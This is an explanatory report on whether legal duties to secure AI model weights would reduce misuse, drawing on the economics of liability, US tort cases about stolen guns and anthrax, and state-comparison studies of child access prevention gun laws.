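# Whether legal duties to secure dangerous AI model weights would reduce misuse

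## Model weights, duties to keep them secure, and the comparison with gun storage

The weights of an AI model are numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn a user's input into an answer. Anyone with the file that contains them and suitable computers can run the model. Some governments now require AI developers to protect weights against theft, partly to prevent misuse, which means deliberate harmful use of a model by a person or group, such as for cyberattacks, fraud or weapons work. Nobody has yet measured whether these requirements reduce misuse. The best-studied precedent is a group of US state laws that make gun owners legally responsible for leaving guns where children can reach them, though the comparison is useful in some respects and misleading in others.

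### What a copy of the weights gives a thief

Training is the expensive part of making a model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. It judged the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief might in any case infer it from the weights. The defender's main advantage is that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice.

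Most people use AI models through hosted access, sending requests to a model on someone else's servers without having its weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how the company running a hosted model can filter requests and answers, keep logs, flag abnormal activity, shut the system down, and roll out a fix to every user at once. These safeguards are outside the model, so they do not apply to a copy run elsewhere. The developer will usually also have trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A copy keeps that training, but whoever has the weights can undo it by training the model further on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past hosted safeguards at a high rate, so for a single forbidden question, a stolen copy may offer little that a patient user of a hosted model could not obtain. The copy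 has a greater advantage for long or repeated work, because nobody can monitor the use or close the account.

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these open-weight releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either once the thief has passed them on. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues, however, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible if a leak is not counted as a theft. The distinction matters less for a law about custody, because in both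 cases the developer has lost control of the weights.

### Who holds weights

Here, a holder is any person or organisation that possesses the gun or model weights to be secured. The developer is the obvious holder of weights, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people within a company have access to them because training involves many teams. RAND thought that a developer could considerably reduce this access, since most jobs that use the weights do not require the ability to read and copy all of them.

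Organisations other than the developer may also hold a model's weights. A cloud company may have them on its machines because it rents out the data centre where the model trains or runs. A deployer, meaning an organisation that runs a model for its own users, may store a copy. A business that only sends requests to the developer's servers has no copy and is not a holder. Contractors may work on the systems where the file sits, and outside evaluators sometimes get full access to test a model before release. A law written for developers can miss some of these holders. California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computing power. That definition does not cover a cloud company that only stores another firm's weights.

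People who download an open-weight model are technically holders too, but requiring them to secure their copies would achieve nothing because, as RAND observes, there is no value in securing particular copies of something everyone can download.

### Three forms of duty

A custodial security duty legally requires the holder of a dangerous thing to keep it from unauthorised people, with a penalty or liability for failing. It commonly takes one of three forms, which a single statute may combine.

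A precaution rule requires the holder to take steps before anything has gone wrong, so an inspector can in principle enforce it without waiting for harm. Some of these rules are specific ("lock the gun in a container"), while others set only a general standard. The European Union's AI Act sets a general standard. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models from unauthorised access, release or theft.

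Liability after harm lets the holder choose the precautions but makes the holder pay if someone obtains the dangerous item and injures somebody with it. Giffords, a gun-control organisation, describes several versions in its summaries of state law. In Connecticut, an owner who broke the storage law is strictly liable if a minor or certain other people use the gun to cause injury or death, so the victim need not prove carelessness. In Oregon, a court must treat a breach of the storage law as negligence if the gun injures someone within two years. Federal law instead shields a handgun owner from some lawsuits if the owner had used a lock.

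A duty to report requires the holder to tell an authority about a loss or break-in. SB 53 requires a developer to report unauthorised access to weights within 15 days of discovering it, but only if the access has led to death or injury. Reporting gives the authorities a chance to respond and, over time, produces a record of incidents that researchers can count, though it does not by itself stop a theft.

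### The gun-storage laws

Child access prevention (CAP) laws penalise adults when a child gets, or could get, an unsecured gun. There is no federal CAP law. The gun-control organisation Everytown counted 26 states and Washington, DC, with such laws as of January 2026, excluding states that prohibit only recklessly handing over a gun. The Journalist's Resource's *Do child access prevention laws prevent gun violence?* dates the first CAP law to 1981 in Missouri, while Boston Children's Hospital's *Child access prevention laws spare gun deaths in children* dates it to 1989 in Florida, probably because Missouri's early law was of the weakest type.

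Researchers rank the laws by how much they require of the owner. The ranking below, from weakest to strictest, follows *Preventable tragedies*, a study of unintentional shootings by children.

| Type of law | When the adult is answerable | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless provision | The adult knowingly or recklessly gives a child a gun | Georgia (handguns only) |
| Negligent storage, child does gain access | A child gets hold of a gun that the adult should have secured | Maryland, Texas |
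| Negligent storage, child could gain access | A child is likely to be able to reach the gun, whether or not one ever does | Minnesota, Vermont |
| General locking requirement | The gun is unlocked while out of the owner's control, whoever lives in the house | Massachusetts, Oregon |

The first and second rows differ in the state of mind that a prosecutor has to prove. The Journalist's Resource explains that recklessness means the adult knew of the risk, while negligence requires only that the adult should have known. Each later row differs from the one before it in the event that triggers the law. Boston Children's Hospital divides the second row further, because some states punish the owner only if the child then uses the gun. Giffords lists Florida and Wisconsin among the states where the law applies only if the child carries the gun or uses it in some way.

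"Strict" here refers to a law's breadth, not the severity of its punishment, and a narrow law can carry heavier penalties than a broad one. Michigan's 2023 law is narrow under Giffords's classification because it applies only when a child carries or uses the gun, but an owner faces up to 15 years in prison if a child uses their unsecured gun to kill someone. California has required nearly all owners to lock up their guns at home since January 2026, and the fine for a first violation is at most $250. (This law is also called Senate Bill 53, but it is unrelated to California's AI law of the same number.) Researchers could reasonably disagree about how to classify Connecticut's law, which requires every owner to lock up unattended guns but imposes criminal liability only if somebody obtains one and causes injury or death.

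Giffords lists 16 states, plus the District of Columbia, where the owner is not liable under the CAP law if the child got to the gun by entering the premises illegally. This common exception matters a great deal for the comparison with AI, because CAP laws are mostly about children who are already in the house, while a duty to secure model weights is largely about people who break in to steal them.

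### How far the comparison holds

Gun storage laws and duties to secure model weights share a basic design. The person who would do the harm is hard for the law to reach in advance, so the law places a duty on the lawful holder, who can keep the gun or the weights out of that person's hands. In both cases, security conflicts with the holder's legitimate use. A gun in a safe takes longer to reach in an emergency, and a model that serves customers has to be online, which, as RAND points out, limits how far a company can isolate it.

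Far more people own guns than hold the weights of leading closed models. Everytown cites survey data from 2024 in which more than one-third of US homes contained a gun, which implies tens of millions of owners. Probably only a few dozen firms hold the weights, even counting cloud companies and deployers. An authority could inspect that many firms every year, but not tens of millions of homes. A duty to secure weights would therefore be easier to enforce than one to secure guns, but its effects would be harder to study because a few dozen firms are a poor sample.

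The people who must be kept out differ at least as much. A gun lock has to stop a curious toddler or a suicidal teenager, and a cheap device may do it. People who might want model weights range from amateur hackers to nation-states, according to Bengio and colleagues. RAND sorts attackers' operations into five categories by resources and skill, and sets five security levels as benchmarks for defences. We can learn little about stopping an intelligence service from a precaution that works against a child. The gun evidence may be somewhat more relevant to employees and contractors who already have passwords, since they are an AI company's closest equivalent to the child in the house.

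Unlike a gun, model weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place, so the holder may never notice the theft. Police may eventually recover a stolen gun, but one theft of weights can supply any number of users, which makes preventing the first theft more valuable. Copying also weakens liability after harm, because a victim would have to show which model the attacker used and where the copy came from. Techniques for tracing a model's ancestry exist, but Bengio and colleagues describe making them robust to modification of the model as an open problem.

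Holders of weights also have strong reasons to prevent theft without a legal duty. The Google DeepMind paper gives two purposes for securing weights, preventing misuse and protecting intellectual property, and the second would remain if no law existed. A duty can therefore add only the security that a firm would not have bought anyway, though that may still be a lot. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially, and state-backed attackers that no single company can handle. Gun owners also have a motive to secure their weapons, and a parent's is especially strong because the most likely victim may be their own child. But a parent who leaves a gun unlocked is probably misjudging a risk to the family, while a developer that underspends on security may be judging its own risk correctly and leaving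 the public to bear the rest.

The gun studies differ from the case of model weights in two more ways. First, much of what CAP laws aim to prevent is accidents and suicide, which are not misuse in the sense used here, so the most relevant evidence is the narrower evidence on violence against other people. Second, someone who fails to steal one model may get the same capability elsewhere, which is called displacement. Children have few other places to get a gun, but a would-be attacker can try hosted access or an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

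### The question in testable form

The testable claim is that legally requiring holders of model weights to secure them makes total harm from misuse lower than it would otherwise be, even after counting people who switch to another model. The claim fails if holders do not change their security in response to the law, if they change it but thieves still get in, or if theft declines but misuse continues by other routes.

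For guns, researchers can approach such a claim directly, because states passed their laws at different times and some never did. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that passed a law with the change in places that did not:

effect = (rate after − rate before, in states with the law) − (rate after − rate before, in states without it)

If deaths per million children fell from 10 to 7 in the first group and from 10 to 9 in the second, the estimated effect would be 2 fewer deaths per million children. The estimate is reliable only if both groups would have followed the same trend had no law passed.

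Nobody can yet measure the effect of a duty to secure model weights as researchers have for gun storage laws. There are no confirmed thefts on the public record, so there is no known rate against which to measure a decline. A duty to report thefts would make the effect harder to measure, since recorded thefts could go up while actual thefts went down. Comparing misuse between states with and without a duty would also show very little, because someone can misuse a model stolen in California from anywhere, whereas a child who finds an unlocked gun in Ohio will most likely fire it in Ohio.

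The evidence therefore has to come from several kinds of source. Comparisons between states of deaths and injuries show whether a duty on holders can change what third parties do. Surveys and court records provide limited evidence on whether owners comply and whether the laws are enforced. *Child Access Prevention Laws and Firearm Storage* (Miller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used an indirect method because no survey had tracked owners' storage habits over time, and Everytown notes how little research exists on prosecutors' use of the laws. Data on gun theft cover intruders more like those AI companies face. Audits of laboratories and other organisations that guard dangerous materials cover holders more like AI companies, since these are professional bodies that a regulator can identify and visit. Evidence on weights themselves includes legal texts, which set out who owes which duties to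 whom, and security assessments, which rely heavily on expert judgement (RAND interviewed 32 specialists for its study). Incident reports record how people who misused AI obtained it, which puts an upper bound on how much misuse better security could have prevented.

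## How a duty on the holder could prevent misuse by someone else

Economists have studied in some detail how the threat of a penalty affects how much care a holder takes. Working out whether the extra care reduces harm by other people requires a separate calculation.

### When a precaution pays

A holder who considers only money will take a precaution if it costs less than it saves in expected penalties, meaning the amount payable multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could spend $2 million a year on tighter control over who can copy its weights, and that this would cut the yearly chance of a theft that leads to serious harm from 3% to 1%. If the developer would owe $500 million after such a theft, the precaution saves an expected $10 million a year (2% of $500 million), so the developer would take it. If victims would win only one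 case in ten, the expected saving falls to $1 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would not take it.

The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general version. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

and the best level of care, x*, makes that sum as small as possible. Under strict liability, the holder pays for the harm however careful it was, so it faces the same sum as society and chooses x*. Under a negligence rule, the holder pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. If the court sets the standard at x*, the holder again chooses x*, because spending less exposes it to the whole bill and spending more gains it nothing.

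American judges were using a rougher form of this reasoning decades earlier. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, ran into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the accident and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

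B < PL

and in this case the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand stressed that the probability and the damage vary with place and time, since a barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbour. By the same logic, security that is adequate for an old, weak model could be negligent for a leading one. A precaution rarely removes a risk entirely, so the useful comparison is between its cost and the reduction in expected harm that it brings.

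For a gun owner, the burden of precautions (B) is small, even allowing for slower access in an emergency. For an AI developer, the burden, the probability of harm (P) and the size of the harm (L) are all hard to estimate. *Unsettled Law* (2024) applies Hand's formula to AI developers and finds it unclear what precautions would be reasonable, because general-purpose models have so many uses. This is less of a problem for securing a model than for designing one, because much the same measures protect a file from theft whatever the model can do. But the model's uses still affect L, and how much security is enough depends on L.

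Shavell points out that a court applying strict liability only has to observe the harm, while a court applying negligence must also determine the optimal level of care, x*, and how much care the holder took. A statute can help by stating the standard in advance. According to the legal publication Lawfare, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they give considerable weight to a breach of industry standards. A law that requires specific protections for weights could therefore strengthen private lawsuits even if no regulator enforced it.

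### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four grounds for choosing between liability after harm and regulation beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

A parent knows far better than a legislature whether a child in the house is curious or in distress, and an AI developer knows its own systems better than any official. By itself, this favours liability, because a firm that must pay for all the harm can choose the cheapest effective protection. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the safety practices of leading AI companies as highly opaque to outsiders, so a court or a victim would struggle to judge them after a theft. Government agencies may also know things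 about foreign intelligence services that a private company does not. These gaps in knowledge make the case for either liability or regulation weaker for weights than for guns, where the useful precaution is obvious.

The threat of damages deters a holder less when the holder could not pay for all the harm that might result. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm and will treat the liability as if it were $30,000. It also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Most gun owners could not pay the damages for a death. A leading AI developer could pay for many deaths or a large fraud, though possibly not for a catastrophe. A small deployer storing a copy of the same weights is in much the same position as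 the gun owner.

A negligence rule gives poor holders a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose a hypothetical deployer has $80 million in assets, and a security failure might cause $1 billion of harm. By spending $1 million, it can reduce the chance of this from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it reduces expected harm by $10 million. Under strict liability, the deployer's expected payment falls only from $1.6 million to $0.8 million, so it will not spend the $1 million. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees it from liability altogether and saves the full $1.6 million, so it will spend the money. This general pattern holds in Shavell's model, although a holder with few enough assets will be careless under either rule.

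Shavell shows why poor holders buy too little insurance to solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would cover losses the person could never have paid. Insurance also reduces the incentive to take care unless the insurer can check the holder's precautions and set the premium accordingly. An insurer can verify fairly easily that a company has installed security equipment, but has more trouble verifying that employees use it properly.

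Weights differ most from guns in the holder's chance of escaping a lawsuit. Police who recover a gun may be able to trace it to its owner, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may not even know that the attacker used AI. Shavell's remedy for holders who are hard to identify is to raise the damages. If a holder pays in only a fraction q of cases, damages of h/q for a harm of h restore the right expected penalty. But higher damages worsen the problem of limited assets. If victims could trace one case in 20, a $1 billion harm would call for damages of $20 billion, and many holders that could pay $1 billion could not pay $20 billion.

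Liability tends to cost less to administer than inspection when harm is rare, because courts and lawyers are needed only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors have to work all the time. Lawsuits are expensive, though, and Shavell cites estimates that administration costs a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. Regulators could afford to routinely inspect the few holders of weights but not every home with a gun, so for those homes the law has to rely on liability or prosecution after an incident.

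These grounds favour regulating holders of weights more strongly than they favour regulating gun owners, but liability still has a use. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally best, since regulators know too little to set perfect rules and liability deters less when those responsible might escape payment. Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence in his writing on tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and the large models behind most AI products. Yet in a conclusion that The ALI Adviser published in 2026, he calls tort inadequate and in some respects perverse as a way of governing frontier AI, partly because society relies on developers to discover the risks. The same problem might arise in security, because a firm that documents its own weaknesses gives a future plaintiff evidence.

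*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also objects that judges and juries without expertise would write the first standards, and that plaintiffs tend to sue the richest party instead of the most culpable one. If a small deployer lost a copy of the weights, people harmed by its misuse would probably sue the developer. This is less unfair than it may look, because the developer can refuse to give its weights to a deployer with poor security. Shavell lists liability for a party with some control over a poorer one among the responses to injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause.

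### When a thief comes between the holder and the victim

The economic model treats the holder as the cause of the harm, but in a theft case someone else commits the crime. To win a negligence claim in the United States, a victim must show that the holder owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the damage directly enough. A third person's crime can defeat the claim if it counts as a "superseding cause", an event that relieves the holder of liability. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, says that such a crime ordinarily does count unless the holder should have realised that its carelessness created a likely opportunity for it.

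*The Second Amendment Right to be Negligent* (McClurg, 2016) documents that courts have generally been reluctant to hold owners responsible for what thieves do with their guns. In one case, a burglar took a gun from a closet at the National Rifle Association's headquarters, and another person used it to kill a robbery victim. A jury found against the association, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and an appeals court agreed, listing nine events that the association would have had to foresee. In Montana, an owner left a loaded pistol under the seat of an unlocked vehicle. Several boys stole it, and it killed one of them, an eleven-year-old. In *Estate of Strever v. Cline*, the state's supreme court upheld judgment for the owner.

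McClurg argues that these courts misapplied ordinary negligence law, which requires the holder to foresee only the general kind of harm, not each step leading to it. A shooting with a stolen gun is the kind of harm that makes it careless to leave a gun unsecured. *The Tortious Second Amendment*, a reply to his article, agrees that courts have misapplied the principles. McClurg adds that courts commonly hold drivers liable when they leave keys in a car that a thief then crashes, and businesses liable when their poor security allows an attack on a customer. He suspects that deference to the constitutional right to bear arms explains the difference. If he is right, the gun cases are a poor guide to how a court would treat stolen weights, because AI companies have no comparable right to invoke.

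Some gun cases are exceptions too. Claims Journal (2006) reported that Massachusetts's highest court allowed a police officer's mother to sue after somebody with unsupervised access to a house took a weapon from its gun cabinet. A lawyer for a gun-control group read the ruling as covering owners who know that a particular person has access. For an AI company, that reading would seem to cover theft by employees and contractors more than by outside hackers. Everytown Law's *Rethinking Legal Responsibility for Stolen Guns* describes two cases in which thieves took pistols that federal agents had left in parked cars in San Francisco. Somebody used each gun in a killing within a month, and the courts refused to dismiss the claims.

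Courts have also disagreed about the liability of professional holders. In *Gallara v. Koskovich* (2003), a New Jersey court found that a gun shop had a duty to guard its stock against theft and later misuse. In 2000, a Texas appeals court upheld judgment for a gun shop after a carjacker used a gun stolen from it in a murder. Congress has since largely settled the matter for guns by barring negligent-security claims against licensed dealers.

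The closest case to a theft of weights concerns anthrax. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing the bacterium, and Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Florida, inhaled it and died. His widow sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from a laboratory with poor security and that samples had been missing from an army institute as early as 1992. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked Florida's supreme court whether such a laboratory owed a duty to the general public. Justice Anstead (2008), writing for the majority in *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens*, answered that it did, because it had created the risk by choosing to work with the material. He added that the care it had to take increased with the risk.

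This reasoning would transfer easily to a developer whose model could help to make a weapon, though the ruling binds only Florida's courts, and a judge might not accept that weights are as dangerous as anthrax. Anstead also emphasised that a duty only allows a case to proceed, and that the widow still had to prove causation. Her complaint at least alleged that the strain could be traced to the army institute. The one dissenting judge would have applied strict liability, but only towards people whom the laboratory should have recognised as likely victims, which excludes the general public. That limit would rule out most claims over misused weights, because the victims could be anywhere.

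A thief who uses stolen weights for fraud commits at least two crimes between the developer's mistake and the victim's loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers the simpler case of a malicious user and concludes that the user's act may be a superseding cause, although a developer that negligently built an easily exploited tool could still bear part of the liability. Juries in most states now divide responsibility by percentage, which makes it fairer to include a careless holder, but the holder may pay only a small part of the damages. If a jury assigned 10% of the blame to a developer, the developer's expected penalty would be a tenth of the figure in Shavell's basic model.

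A precaution rule avoids most of these difficulties, because a regulator need only prove that the required protection was missing. Much then depends on which protection the rule requires. McClurg points out that the federal law shielding handgun owners who use a lock accepts cheap childproofing devices that do little to stop a thief. An owner can therefore be shielded from lawsuits over theft without taking any serious precaution against it. An AI law that excused every developer with basic password controls would have the same flaw.

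### Estimating the share of misuse prevented

Even a holder that responds perfectly to the law can prevent only the misuse that would have passed through its hands. A simple product puts an approximate figure on this. Start with all the harm from misuse in a year and let s be the share that begins with a security failure by a holder the law covers. The duty raises the proportion of holders with adequate security by c. A compliant holder stops a share e of the thefts that would otherwise succeed. Of the people whom this blocks, a share d obtain the same capability elsewhere, which leaves 1 − d who do not. The share of misuse prevented is therefore

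s × c × e × (1 − d)

Two hypothetical cases show how the factors interact. One resembles a law about guns in family homes, and the other a law about model weights.

| Factor | Household guns (invented) | Model weights (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| s: share of misuse that begins with a covered holder's security failure | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| c: rise in compliance caused by the duty | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| e: share of thefts that a compliant holder stops | 0.7 | 0.6 |
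| 1 − d: share of blocked people who find no substitute | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of misuse prevented | about 7.6% | 1.5% |

The law on weights changes the behaviour of more than three times the share of holders that the gun law does, but it prevents much less misuse because few cases begin with a theft and half of the blocked thieves go elsewhere. If s, the share of misuse that begins with a theft, is 0.1, then even perfect compliance, perfect security and no displacement would together prevent only 10% of misuse. For AI, the main evidence on s comes from incident reports. For guns, comparisons between states measure the combined effect of all the factors and do not show which one was responsible.

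The formula assumes that hardly anyone complied before the law. If half of the gun owners in the first case already locked up their guns, there would be fewer thefts to begin with, and the same change in behaviour would remove about 11.6% of misuse instead of 7.6%. The shares should also measure harm, not the number of incidents. If one theft of weights in a decade enabled an attack worse than thousands of ordinary frauds, s would be tiny if measured by incidents but very large if measured by harm.

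### Why copying changes the sum

In the product, each theft counts as a separate loss, so halving the number of thefts halves the harm. This is roughly right for guns but not for weights, because one stolen copy can supply any number of users. Once a thief has published a model or sold it widely, preventing theft from every other holder does almost nothing to reduce the harm.

The relevant risk is then the chance that at least one holder fails. Suppose that ten organisations hold copies of a model and each faces an independent 5% chance of theft in a year. The chance that all ten avoid theft is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. If a legal duty halves every holder's risk to 2.5%, the chance of a leak falls to about 22%, which is a large reduction, though slightly less than half.

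The gain shrinks if the duty misses a weak holder. Let one of the ten have a 50% chance of theft while the others remain at 5%. The chance of a leak is then about 68%, and halving the risk of the nine better-protected holders reduces it only to about 60%. Halving the weak holder's risk alone would reduce it to about 53%, a better result from improving one organisation than from improving nine. In practice the difference may be larger still, since a determined attacker who finds nine holders well protected will concentrate on the tenth. (Real risks are also not independent, because holders use much of the same software and a single flaw could expose several of them at once.)

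A law that covers developers but not the cloud companies and deployers that store their models could therefore improve security at most holders and hardly reduce misuse. The threat of damages is least likely to motivate the holder with the weakest security if that holder is also the poorest. Negligence liability also does little to limit the number of copies. In Shavell's analysis, a party that takes due care is not liable for the risk that remains, so it has too little reason to limit how much of the risky activity it undertakes. A developer with good security at each site could keep adding sites, each with its own small chance of theft, without increasing its liability.

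### When the gain is delay

Even a low yearly risk makes a leak likely over several years. In the example with ten equally protected holders, if the duty cuts each holder's yearly risk from 5% to 2.5%, the average wait for a first leak rises from about two and a half years to about four and a half. How useful the extra two years are depends on what happens during them.

A lock that keeps a suicidal teenager from a gun for one evening may save a life if the crisis passes. But an intelligence service that fails to steal a model in March will probably still want it in June, so delaying the theft would have to reduce misuse in some way other than by giving the thief time to lose interest.

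One way a duty can help is by preventing or delaying theft until an equally capable model is freely available. Suppose a thief would have taken a model two months after its completion, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear after ten months. Preventing the theft keeps the capability from unauthorised users for at most eight months. Delaying it to the sixth month does so for at most four. In the formula, d therefore changes over time. It may be low when a model is new, and it approaches 1 once anyone can download an equivalent. The delay is most valuable if defenders use it, for example by having the model search widely used software for flaws and repairing them before attackers have a comparable tool. Without such repairs, the duty may only postpone the same attacks.

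## Comparisons across states: deaths and injuries of children

Most researchers who have compared death records between states have found that fewer children die of gunshot wounds in states with gun storage laws. The difference varies widely with the type of law and the cause of death, and some of the largest estimates probably include the effects of other differences between states.

### How a comparison between states can mislead

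Comparing a state's death rate before and after its law would give a poor answer, because rates change for many other reasons. Cummings, Grossman and colleagues (1997), in *State Gun Safe Storage Laws and Child Mortality Due to Firearms*, report that accidental gun deaths among US children under 15 fell from 0.72 per 100,000 in 1979 to 0.32 in 1994, a period when most states had no storage law. Difference-in-differences removes this shared trend. Most of the gun studies use a version that works with proportions:

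rate ratio = (rate after ÷ rate before, in states with the law) ÷ (rate after ÷ rate before, in states without it)

Suppose deaths fall from 10 to 6 per million children in states that pass a law and from 20 to 16 in the others. The rate falls to 0.6 of its earlier level in the first group and 0.8 in the second. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, so the rate in the states with the law is 25% lower than if it had followed the trend elsewhere. Comparing the absolute declines would show no effect, since the rate fell by 4 per million in both groups. Comparing proportional changes is better if the national trend removes the same share of deaths everywhere, which researchers usually have to assume.

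Gun deaths of children are also rare enough for chance to hide a real effect. *Child Access Prevention Firearm Laws and Firearm Fatalities Among Children* (Azad, Monuteaux and colleagues, 2020) reports 13,697 gun deaths of children under 15 between 1991 and 2016, or 0.89 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, a state with two million children of that age would have about 18 deaths a year. A law that prevented 13% of them, the average effect in that study, would save two or three children a year, while chance alone would typically move the count by about four in either direction. Researchers therefore have to combine many states and years. They report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that the data do not rule out.

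If a state passes several gun laws at about the same time, a study can mistake the effect of a background check or a waiting period for the effect of the storage law. Azad and colleagues adjusted for three other kinds of gun law. *Adolescent Suicide, Household Firearm Ownership, and the Effects of Child Access Prevention* (Kivisto, Kivisto and colleagues, 2020) adjusted for the total number of other gun laws in each state. Neither adjustment can separate the effects of two laws that states nearly always pass together.

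Comparing early adopters with late ones can even reverse the result. Suppose a law lowers deaths by 2 per million after five years and by 5 after ten, and nothing else changes. State A passes it in 1990 and State B in 1995, both starting from 10 deaths per million. Between 1995 and 2000, the rate falls from 10 to 8 in State B and from 8 to 5 in State A, where the law's effect is still growing. A researcher who uses State A as the comparison will conclude that the law raised deaths in State B by 1 per million, although it lowered deaths in both states. An ordinary regression with one term for each state and one for each year automatically includes some comparisons of this kind. These comparisons carry less weight when many states never pass the law, and about half the states still had no storage law in 2016.

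### Accidental deaths under the first laws

Cummings and colleagues studied the 12 states that passed storage laws between 1989 and 1993. They compared each state's death rate under the law with its own earlier rate, after adjusting for the national trend. Accidental gun deaths among children under 15 were 23% lower than expected (95% confidence interval 6% to 37%). In the years covered, 129 children died in accidental shootings in those states. By this estimate, about 168 would have died without the laws, a difference of 39 deaths over five years, or about eight a year. If laws in all the other states had reduced deaths by the same percentage, they would have prevented about 43 more a year.

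Accidental deaths in the two years before each storage law were almost exactly at their usual level. This suggests that the laws did not follow unusually bad years, after which deaths would have fallen back to normal anyway.

A second check showed that the effect differed between states by more than chance would explain, and that it varied with the severity of the penalty. In California, Connecticut and Florida, where a violation could be a felony (a serious crime), accidental deaths were 41% lower than expected. In the nine states with lighter penalties they were 14% higher, with a range from 15% lower to 52% higher. The whole national result therefore came from three states. Severe penalties may make owners act, which would fit Shavell's model, but the researchers accept that something else about those three states could explain the gap. They also looked at penalties only after finding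 that the effect varied, and with 12 states it is easy to find some feature that the successful ones share.

The figures for young adults also complicate the comparison. Accidental gun deaths fell by 32% among children under 10 and by 14% among those aged 10 to 14, but they also fell by 16% among people aged 20 to 24, whom the laws do not cover. The 14% and 16% falls could both be due to chance. Locked cabinets may also protect 20-year-olds living at home, but gun accidents may equally have been declining faster in these states for some other reason.

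*Reexamining the association between child access prevention gun laws and unintentional shooting* (2000) added three more years of data and three more state laws, and estimated a 17% decline, slightly smaller than the earlier estimate. Azad and colleagues describe further research that found clear reductions in certain states, such as Florida and California. The early evidence is consistent with storage laws preventing accidents in some places, but it does not show that the next state to pass one would see the same decline.

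### Reconciling 13%, 59% and 29%

Azad and colleagues had far more years of data after the laws took effect. They compared states with negligent-storage laws with all other states, adjusting for gun ownership, crime, policing and several other characteristics. Gun deaths among children under 15 were 13% lower under these laws (7% to 18%), with accidents, suicides and homicides each 12% to 15% lower. They then grouped the laws by what must happen before the owner is liable.

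| Type of law | All gun deaths | Accidental gun deaths | Injury deaths without a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless provision | 6% higher (3% lower to 16% higher) | 15% higher (2% lower to 34% higher) | No clear difference |
| Negligent storage, child uses the gun | 9% lower (1% to 16%) | 6% lower (20% lower to 10% higher) | 5% lower (1% to 9%) |
| Negligent storage, child gains access | 13% lower (2% to 22%) | 11% lower (21% lower to 4% higher) | No clear difference |
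| Negligent storage, child could gain access | 28% lower (1% to 48%) | 59% lower (49% to 68%) | 15% lower (6% to 23%) |

The 13% figure is an average over all negligent-storage laws and all gun deaths, while the 59% figure covers only accidental deaths under the strictest laws. Boston Children's Hospital, where several of the researchers work, opened its news release with the two figures in consecutive sentences, as if both referred to all gun deaths. Accidents made up 19% of the deaths, so a 59% cut in accidental deaths lowers the total by about 11%. The rest of the 28% reduction in the table comes from estimated falls of 23% in homicides and 26% in suicides, and the confidence intervals for both are consistent with no effect.

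The remaining figure, 29%, is the share of deaths the researchers estimate would have been avoided if every state had had the strictest type of law throughout the period. That is 3,929 of the 13,697 deaths, or about 150 a year. The share is close to the 28% because few of the deaths happened in places that already had such a law. Giving every state at least some kind of negligent-storage law would have prevented 9% of deaths, or about 47 a year.

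The larger of these two estimates is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 2,394 to 5,267 deaths, and the same calculation for single years puts the share of avoidable deaths anywhere from minus 23% in 2011 to 71% in 2014. The estimate also assumes that the strictest law would work as well in a state with widespread gun ownership as it did in the few states that chose it. California, the most populous state, had a weaker law until it adopted the strictest type in 2013.

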